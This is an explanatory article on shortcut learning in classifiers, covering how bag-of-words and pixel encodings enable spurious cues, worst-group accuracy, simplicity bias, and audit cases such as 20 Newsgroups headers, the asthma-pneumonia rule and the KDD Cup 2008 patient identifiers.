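# Shortcuts from bag-of-words and pixel encodings, and whether auditing features can find them in large models

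## Bag-of-words, pixel vectors and the shortcuts they allow

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches correct answers from the wrong evidence. The usual setting is classification, where training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it accurately predicts the known labels of a set of examples. Training doesn't specify which properties of an example the model should use. If most photographs of cows also show grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected failures of this kind from vision, language and medicine and argued that many of them are instances of the same problem.

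Learners do arithmetic, so they need a rule that turns a text, an image or a record into numbers. This rule, called the *encoding*, determines which cues a learner can use.

### Word counts

The *bag-of-words* encoding represents a text by counting each vocabulary word and ignores word order. *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes splitting each text into words, giving each distinct word a fixed column number, and counting how often each word occurs. The result is a table with one row per text and one column per word.

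A bag-of-words encoding counts how many times each vocabulary word appears in a text. If the vocabulary is "bites", "cat", "dog", "man" and "sleeps", in that order, "Dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). "Man bites dog" becomes the same vector, so no learner, however large, can give the two sentences different labels. "The cat sleeps" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), which omits "the" because it isn't in the vocabulary.

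Bag-of-words is often good enough for sorting texts by topic, because a text full of "stocks" and "investors" is probably about finance whatever order the words come in. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones recovers some of the order ("dog bites" and "man bites" are different columns) but makes the vocabulary much longer. Even with single words, by the estimate in the scikit-learn documentation, 10,000 short emails use about 100,000 distinct words between them. Any one email contains only 100 to 1,000 of these, so nearly all of the table is zeros. Each column still counts a known word or pair of words, which anyone can look up.

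### Pixel vectors

A *pixel vector* encodes an image as a list of its pixel values. The standard teaching example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Reading the rows in order gives 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The pixel in row *r* and column *c* is at position 28(*r* − 1) + *c* in the list.

Now suppose the image shows a plain vertical stroke, a crude figure 1, one pixel wide and twenty high, running down column 14 from row 5 to row 24. Its twenty white pixels sit at positions 126, 154, 182 and so on up to 658. Move the stroke one pixel to the right and they sit at 127, 155, 183 and so on up to 659. Every position that held a 1 now holds a 0, and the two lists have no white pixel in common. In straight-line distance the shifted stroke is √40 ≈ 6.3 away from the original, while a completely black image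 is only √20 ≈ 4.5 away. So by this measure a blank picture is closer to the original than the same stroke one pixel over. (Real pen strokes are thicker, so they overlap more with their shifted copies. The direction matters too: move this stroke down instead of sideways and nineteen of its twenty pixels stay white.)

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that the main deficiency of fully connected networks for images is that they have no built-in tolerance for shifts. In these networks, every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. The usual remedy was to centre each digit and scale it to a standard size before encoding it, which never works perfectly. They also pointed out that the order of the pixels doesn't affect the outcome of training, provided it is the same for every image. If all the digits are scrambled by one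 fixed rule, a person sees noise, but a fully connected network does no worse because it never had any information about which pixels were neighbours.

Unlike a bag-of-words, which permanently discards word order, a pixel vector still contains the whole image, and anyone who knows the row length can rebuild it. A large enough fully connected network could in principle learn to ignore shifts, as LeCun and colleagues acknowledged, but it would need a very large number of examples to learn similar detectors separately at many positions. Convolutional networks avoid most of this by applying the same small detector everywhere in the image, but shifts can still affect them. In an MNIST experiment in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a one-pixel shift lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network with pooling, which summarises small blocks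 of neighbouring values. Accuracy recovered when the shift was an exact multiple of the block width.

### Shortcuts and the worst group

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use. It can be an input coordinate, such as the count of "dog" or the brightness at position 126, or a pattern in the numbers that a model computes internally. The *intended signal* is the property that the designers want the model to base its prediction on. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses such a link and fails where the link no longer holds.

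The most convenient illustration is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the intended signal and the background is the cue. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts for the 4,795 training images:

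| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images, or 95.0% of the training set, so it would look like a respectable classifier. It is wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that each class in the test set splits evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rule is right only half the time there.

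Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy in any group, where each group contains the examples with one combination of label *y* and cue *a*.

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,\,a)} P(\text{prediction} = y \mid y, a)$$

The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images drawn in the training proportions, and 60.0% in its worst group. Since it did better than the rule in that group, it must have used the bird to some extent. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so the weakness could not be detected from training accuracy.

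A group with 56 training images may do badly on this measure partly because the group is so small, so a low score doesn't by itself prove that the background is to blame. The measure also requires someone to name the cue before anyone can form the groups, a limitation that matters more for large models. Sagawa and colleagues could name the cue because they had themselves put it in the data.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain that correlation. If only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and label exists only in that dataset. Adding data from other photographers might remove the signature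 link, but it wouldn't remove the link between waterbirds and water.

### What an encoding keeps and what it throws away

An encoding can allow a shortcut by keeping incidental material. If a spam filter is given whole emails, header included, the name of a mail server gets its own column, just like "refund" or "prize", and nothing in the vector marks which words are content. Similarly, a border, a caption or a photographer's tag in an image is just more pixels. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a well-known medical case in which a model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Radiology technicians lay a small metal token on the patient, in slightly different places at different hospitals, and the model had learned to detect the token. Because pneumonia was also more common among patients at some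 hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital helped considerably in predicting the diagnosis.

One fix is to remove such material beforehand. For text, there are ready-made lists of "stop words" to delete (such as "and" and "the"), but which words are safe to delete depends on the task. The scikit-learn documentation notes that stop words can help to identify writing style, and warns that popular lists may include words that are highly informative for some tasks, such as "computer".

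Discarding structure can also lead to shortcuts by removing the intended signal and leaving only the cues. Suppose a learner has to sort news reports into dog-bites-man and man-bites-dog, and most of the second kind come from one tabloid whose name appears in the text. The two events produce identical word counts. The only column that helps separate the classes is the one for the tabloid's name, so a learner that minimises its errors will put its weight there.

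A small experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows something similar with pixels. They trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the label. It had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. With pixels as coordinates, the position rule is very simple, since it only requires adding up the brightness in two quarters of the image and subtracting the brightness in the other two. No such simple sum can detect a star wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, by its design, could not have taken this shortcut. The images and labels would be the same for both networks, so the difference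 depends on whether position is available as a simple cue.

### Features without names

Large models still start from an encoding that people designed. A language model receives text as an ordered sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many image models cut the picture into small square patches and record where each patch came from. A person can read these inputs, and they discard far less than word counts do. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become different sequences. But these encodings don't filter out incidental material any more than word counts or pixel vectors do, so the model still receives the email header and the photographer's tag.

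Models that use word order can learn shortcuts too. Sagawa and colleagues also trained BERT, an early language model that reads tokens in sequence, to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the training sentences had often used words like "never" and "nothing" in their contradictions, a cue that is also available to a bag-of-words model. BERT scored 82.5% on average, but 65.7% in the worst of the six groups formed by the label and whether a negation word was present.

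Everything after the input does change. In the older design that LeCun and colleagues described, an engineer wrote the feature extractor by hand and only the classifier learned from data. Their convolutional networks learned the extractor too, and large models do this on an enormous scale. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, the *activations*, from the layer before, and the prediction depends on patterns in those numbers that nobody chose or labelled. Geirhos and colleagues observe that ordinary training does not require a network's intermediate representations to be interpretable by humans.

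Input features differ in how clearly they are labelled. A bag-of-words column is labelled with its word, while a pixel is identified only by its position. Position 126, for example, is row 5, column 14, which tells a reader almost nothing until someone lays out all 784 weights as a picture. Feature hashing, which saves memory, assigns words to columns by a formula and keeps no record of which word went where, so the columns lose their labels even though the features are still words. An auditor could recover most of the labels by running every word in a dictionary through the formula, but there is no such dictionary for the activations of a large model.

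### List, judge, test

A *feature-level audit* is a search for shortcuts in which an auditor lists the features a model uses, judges which of them belong to the task, and tests whether the others drive its output. This might take an afternoon for a simple spam filter that uses word counts. The auditor sorts the words by weight, finds the name of a mail server near the top, decides that it doesn't belong to the task, deletes it from a batch of emails, and counts how many predictions change.

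The deletion is necessary because a feature's presence on the list is weak evidence that the model relies on it. If several columns carry the same information, removing one changes nothing, and a large model can compute a feature that barely affects its answer.

An auditor has to decide what a model is for before calling any feature a shortcut, because no statistic settles the question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. In statistics "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or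 because it was harmful. These definitions can conflict. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon affects both, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but someone could still use it to predict tides fairly well.

To audit a large model, the auditor must first extract a list of readable features from its activations. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The resulting list may be incomplete, and the names people give its entries may be wrong, whereas in a bag-of-words encoding we know which word each column counts. Worst-group accuracy can't reveal the missing features, because it works only for cues that somebody has already named. Can an audit of learned features find the shortcuts in a large model, including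 the ones nobody thought to look for?

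## Why a learner takes the shortcut

Naive Bayes classifies text using word counts, and its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. That arithmetic shows how the name of a mail server can outweigh all the words about an email's topic.

### A weight for every word

During training, the classifier estimates how often each word occurs in each class. Given a new text, it picks the class most likely to have produced those words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, set out the two assumptions that make this manageable: word order doesn't matter, and words are independent of each other once the class is known. Independence lets the classifier multiply the probabilities of the words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a spam filter, the score is

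$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ordinary})}+\sum_{w} n_w \log\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

where *n<sub>w</sub>* is the number of times word *w* appears in the email. The filter answers "spam" if the score is above zero. Every word therefore has a fixed weight, which is the log of the ratio of its frequencies in the two classes.

Suppose the name of a mail server appears in 30% of spam emails and 1% of ordinary ones. Its weight is the log of that ratio, ln 30 ≈ 3.4. A topical word like "offer" might appear in 13% of spam and 10% of ordinary emails, which gives it a weight of ln 1.3 ≈ 0.26. Ten such words add up to about 2.6, so the server's name outweighs all ten together. An ordinary email that passed through that server would need thirteen words that count as strongly against spam as "offer" counts for it to cancel out the server's name.

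(These percentages are shares of emails. McCallum and Nigam, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, explain that one common version of naive Bayes counts this way, while another counts shares of all the words in a class. In the version that counts emails, a missing word has a weight too. An email without the server's name gets ln(0.70/0.99) ≈ −0.35, so the cue is strong when present and weak when absent.)

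The independence assumption strengthens the shortcut. McCallum and Nigam call the assumption clearly false for most real tasks, and it fails for email headers because their words appear in fixed groups. If three header words always appear together, each with a weight of 3.4, the filter adds 10.2 for a single piece of evidence. Logistic regression avoids this overcounting by fitting all the weights jointly, but it still gives a large weight to a word that separates the classes well. Both methods compute the weights from the training examples alone, without any information about the filter's purpose.

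### Should any single word predict the label?

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example in which naive Bayes learns from five very short film reviews and then classifies "predictable with no fun". It correctly labels this negative, but it counts "fun" as a positive word and "no" as a negative one, because "no" occurred in one negative training review. A human reader would understand that "no" reverses "fun".

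Gardner, Merrill and colleagues generalized this observation in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argued that understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning that each reveal little alone, so no single word should predict the label in a proper test of understanding. With two labels, the probability of each label given any one word should be exactly one half. They call tasks that meet this condition *competency problems*, and they count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and a positive label in film reviews, since the word can appear in sarcastic or negated sentences.

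Real datasets break the condition because people write them. In the model Gardner and colleagues use, a writer thinks of an example, notices that it pairs some word with an unexpected label, and discards it with probability *r*. The share of the word's occurrences that carry the expected label then becomes 1/(2 − *r*). A writer who discards 18% of the unexpected pairings raises the share from 0.50 to 0.55.

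To detect such a word, they compare its observed share *p̂* with the share *p*<sub>0</sub> that it would have if it carried no information:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs. With two classes, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, so a share of 0.55 gives *z* = 0.1√*n*, which is about 3.2 at 1,000 occurrences and 10 at 10,000. Testing every word in a vocabulary of 28,000 creates many chances for a false alarm. Correcting for this at the strict significance level that Gardner and colleagues chose raises the required *z* to about 5, which the word reaches at about 2,500 occurrences.

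So a bigger dataset from the same writers contains more detectable artifacts, because the bias stays the same while the random error around it shrinks. But *z* measures how sure we can be that a correlation exists, not how strong it is. With balanced classes, naive Bayes would give this word a weight of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 at either dataset size.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They found far more suspicious words than earlier studies of annotation artifacts in SNLI had, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". They then gave single words to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model gave entailment a probability 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9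 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap for another model was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so these gaps may not reflect how the models treat the same words in full sentences.

### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein (2022) argued in *Informativeness and Invariance* that an auditor can't find shortcuts by statistics alone, because a word can correlate with a label without being spurious. In his example, a dataset's reviewers happen to like pizza, and both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

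He made the point precise with a toy grammar whose sentences have a subject, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and the adjective affect the sentiment. Each part is uninformative on its own only if writers are equally positive about every subject and use negation in exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. People don't write like that, so nearly every word will correlate with the label.

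A word can also matter a great deal to the label and still have a *z* of zero. In perfectly balanced data, "wasn't" by itself doesn't help predict the label, yet swapping it for "was" reverses the sentiment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in language tasks are words the label really does depend on, so requiring predictions to stay the same when those words change is not a solution.

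I think the two sides disagree less than it seems.

Gardner and colleagues accept "amazing" as a useful cue for sorting reviews accurately, and object only to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. That distinction depends on what the classifier is for, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the task. McCallum and Nigam sorted university web pages into types and found that "my" was the fourth most informative word, because students use it on their homepages. Whether "my" is a shortcut depends on which pages the classifier will later have to sort.

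### Predictivity and availability

Word statistics describe the data, but two learners can treat the same data differently. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

To vary availability and predictiveness independently, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it no more often. They multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results to form the input. Scaling up one direction made that feature more available without making it more predictive. They then measured how much more each trained model relied on the shortcut than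 a statistically optimal classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough scaling, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with network depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's scaling and *μ* rises with its predictivity. For features that are 90% and 85% predictive, *μ* is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scaling is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other's. In a linear network,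 scaling makes no difference. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### Simplicity bias

How easy a feature is to use depends on the shape of the boundary it requires, as well as on its scale. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as that feature allows. For example, colour needs only one straight piece to separate white swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape is more reliable but needs a much more complicated boundary.

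In their artificial data, a single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes, while along each of the other coordinates, positive and negative examples alternated in bands. To find out which coordinates a network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates between examples and measured how much its performance dropped. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered performance to chance, but shuffling all the banded ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

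The networks preferred the simple coordinate even when relying on it made them less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to that coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each banded coordinate still predicted all of them. The networks used the noisy coordinate anyway and scored about 95% on new data. Without that coordinate, the same networks learned the bands and scored 100%.

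A learner probably takes the shortcut because training runs out of errors to learn from. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain that once a cue classifies most examples correctly and confidently, those examples barely change the model. Only the exceptions still change it much, and a large network can memorise them. The noisy experiment fits this account, since the networks scored 98% to 99.9% on their training data but about 95% on new data. So does the earlier Waterbirds network, whose weakness in its worst group didn't show on the training images.

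But that network still partly used the birds. The all-or-nothing preference comes from data built to have one very simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

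### Background and shape in a pixel vector

A small example shows why both ideas matter for images. In a black 28 × 28 image, two neighbouring white pixels form either a vertical or a horizontal bar. The bar can be anywhere, and if it runs off an edge, it continues on the opposite side. Over all positions, each pixel is white equally often for vertical and horizontal bars, so no single pixel predicts the label. Any weighted sum of the pixels therefore has the same average for both classes, so no threshold on the sum can separate them. A network with a hidden layer can separate them by checking whether neighbouring pixels are white together.

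Changing the background of the vertical-bar images from black (0) to dark grey (0.1) raises their total brightness from 2 to about 80, while the horizontal-bar images stay at 2. A learner can then classify every image by summing its pixels and applying one threshold. The grey background is also a larger signal than the bar, because it moves the pixel vector by 2.8, while the bar's vector has length 1.4.

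A linear classifier uses the background here because it cannot represent the direction of the bar. A deep network can represent both, but training favours the background because it is a simple, prominent cue, while the bar's direction is complicated and faint. Moving to a more powerful model therefore does not by itself remove the shortcut.

Hermann and colleagues found the same tendency in photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of the network in the earlier Waterbirds experiment, on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown outside their usual habitat fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy again. These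 changes don't affect how well the background predicts the label, so the improvement is good evidence that the background's size and colour had made it easier to use.

### Do generative classifiers escape?

Most modern classifiers are *discriminative*, meaning they learn the probability of the label given the input. A *generative* classifier learns how probable each input is under each label, and chooses the label that makes the input most probable, allowing for how common each label is. Naive Bayes is generative, and it readily used the server's name as a shortcut. But naive Bayes is a crude model of text, and Li and colleagues argued that powerful generative models would do better, because a model that has to account for the whole input can't stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

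Their results on five benchmarks supported this. On Waterbirds, with every model trained from scratch, the generative classifier scored 79.4% in the worst group, against 32.2% for ordinary discriminative training. They also tested CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label. The generative classifier again did better in the worst group, although its average accuracy was lower.

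Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon, came to the opposite conclusion for text. They began with artificial data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and trained a discriminative and a generative network of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) in the same way. The discriminative network did better both on average and in the worst group. They then tested the language models BERT and GPT-2, using BERT discriminatively and GPT-2 generatively. On CivilComments, the two teams' results point in opposite directions:

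| CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Li and colleagues, generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, BERT (discriminative) | 93.0% | 44.8% |
| Kasa and colleagues, GPT-2 (generative) | 88.3% | 32.8% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams chose their models. Li and colleagues selected for accuracy averaged equally over the two classes, which rewards a model for catching the rarer toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues selected for a score weighted by class size, which rewards this much less. Their most extreme result, a worst-group accuracy of zero for the smallest generative model, probably has little to do with shortcuts. That model also had 88.6% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.833, the same scores it would get by labeling every comment harmless if 88.6% of the comments were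 harmless.

Kasa and colleagues also had a language model rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean style, and paired each style with one sentiment. When the pairing held in 90% of training reviews, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of style and sentiment fell to nearly zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT. Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the same test if the four groups were of similar size, because one group near zero would cap the average at about 75%.

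The text experiments used a single random seed, and BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than their training objective. Li and colleagues compared the two objectives on CivilComments using identical architectures, and the generative model scored 61.4% in the worst group, against 35.7% for the discriminative one. In their artificial experiments, however, the discriminative method was sometimes better, particularly when the core feature was less reliable. Generative training may help on some data, but an auditor can't assume it will.

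### From tendencies to a particular model

Researchers set the availability of each feature in artificial data, but they cannot determine it in advance for real data. Hermann and colleagues found that a trained network relied too much on the Waterbirds background, and inferred from this that the background was more available. Li and colleagues concede that the quantities in their artificial experiments are hard to map onto a realistic image or text dataset.

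Knowing the data, the cue and the training method isn't enough to work out how much a particular model depends on the cue. Kasa and colleagues tested a variant of GPT-2 on CivilComments that read the comment first and then predicted the label. A large version trained from scratch scored 54.0% in the worst group, while a version that started from the standard pretrained model scored 40.6% with the same comments and identity groups. Finding out what a model uses requires examining that model, which for naive Bayes only means reading a list of words and their weights.

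## Reading the weights of models with named inputs

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains about 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, and the task is to identify each post's group. The posts include headers, signatures and quotations from earlier posts, so a classifier can often recognise a group without using words about its topic.

### What separates the newsgroups

In scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, the library's developers train naive Bayes on four of the groups, covering atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. The 2,034 training posts contain 34,118 distinct words. An older edition of the page, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, prints the ten top-ranked words for each group:

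| Group | Top-ranked words |
|---|---|
| Atheism | sgi, livesey, atheists, writes, people, caltech, com, god, keith, edu |
| Graphics | organization, thanks, files, subject, com, image, lines, university, edu, graphics |
| Space | toronto, moon, gov, com, alaska, access, henry, nasa, edu, space |
| Religion | article, writes, kent, people, christian, jesus, sandvik, edu, com, god |

In the atheism list, only "atheists", "god" and perhaps "people" relate to the topic. "Edu" and "com" are the ends of email addresses, while "sgi", "livesey", "caltech" and "keith" come from the names and addresses of two people who were posting at the time. "Organization", "subject" and "lines" are header fields, and "article" and "writes" come from the line that introduces a quotation.

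The current edition instead prints mostly words like "the", "of" and "to", although the comment underneath still describes headers and email addresses. The code probably ranks words by their frequency within a group, without comparing it to their frequency in other groups. An auditor who saw only the current list would find little suspicious except "edu".

A second worked example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, uses a linear classifier and multiplies each weight by the word's average value in the training posts. It also leaves out stop words and words that appear in more than half of the posts. The top five words for atheism are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". To explain "caltech", the developers searched the posts for the word and found a reply that quoted an email address containing both "keith" and "caltech".

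The naive Bayes example also measures how much this material affects the macro F-score, an average over the groups that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. The classifier scored 0.882 on the original test posts. It scored 0.773 after the developers stripped headers, signatures and quotations from those posts, and 0.770 after they retrained it on stripped posts. The fall of about 0.11 probably overstates the effect of the shortcuts, because quotations contain real discussion as well as names.

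Stripping is also imperfect, as the developers warn. In the linear example, the top words for atheism after stripping are "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". Someone who doesn't know how the encoding made the "don" column could mistake it for another contributor's name, but it is probably the first half of "don't", which scikit-learn's default rule splits at the apostrophe.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated atheism posts from Christianity posts. It was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, so it had no single weight per word. They therefore used LIME, their method for approximating a model near one input with a short list of weighted words. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the words behind its predictions included the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared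 in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of prolific posters.

To estimate how well the classifier would do elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each side. They compared it with a version trained on posts from which people had removed many of the misleading words:

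| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion that was useful there. Choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy on newsgroup posts would favor the one that did worse on the web pages.

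### Asthma and pneumonia

A mail header is easy to dismiss as irrelevant. The best-known medical case involved a real symptom history and a correlation that was true.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

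Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal this problem because the test patients had received the same care. The correlation would no longer hold once hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, since they could send asthmatics home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the team assumed these had learned the asthma pattern too. It could have retrained them without the asthma feature, but it could not tell what other patterns needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

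Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a *generalized additive model*, which computes a patient's log odds of dying as

$$\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve for one input, such as age, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is a surface for a pair of inputs. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 surfaces, so a doctor could look through graphs of all of them. It also had a slightly higher AUC than the less readable models it was compared with. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

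| Model | AUC on pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues say that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, slightly more than the additive model's lead of 0.014. The readable model therefore gave up little accuracy, if any, on a table of 46 medical measurements.

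The new model learned the asthma pattern again. Caruana and colleagues describe two possible repairs, though they don't describe clinicians making either. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Without the term, the model predicts the same risk for an asthmatic as for an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous without intensive care. To redraw the term, the expert needs to know how much asthma raises the risk without that care, which is hard to estimate from the data because so few asthmatics went without it.

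Reading every graph also revealed problems the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive treatment was again responsible. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the dataset contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered normal rates as zero. This method found these cues without anyone having to name them in advance, which measuring worst-group accuracy would require.

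That kind of reading becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They examined the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead of the whole model.

### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

The KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to find breast cancer in X-ray images of 1,712 patients. The organisers supplied 117 numerical features for each suspicious spot, without explaining any of them, along with a patient identifier. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, the winners' report, found that the identifier predicted cancer:

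| Patient identifier | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The split was even sharper in the last group, where all 18 cancer patients had identifiers below 4,870,000 and only three healthy patients did. The pattern also held in the competition's test data.

A single weight on the raw number would have shown little of this, because the cancer rate doesn't steadily rise or fall with the identifier. Perlich and colleagues found the pattern by plotting the data and then gave the model four ranges instead of one number. This raised a linear classifier's score for ranking suspicious spots from 0.0834 to 0.0882, out of a possible 0.1. The other task was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy. Models without the identifier typically put a cancer patient among the first 200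 or so names, while with it the first one came at around 1,100.

Perlich and colleagues guessed that the data came from several institutions with different cancer rates. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

Deleting the identifier would not have removed the shortcut. Using only the non-cancerous spots, Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's identifier range from the 117 unexplained features. They identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. The images apparently differed between sources, perhaps because of machine calibration, so a model could partly infer the source and its cancer rate without the identifier. Every entrant probably benefited, including those who never looked at the identifiers.

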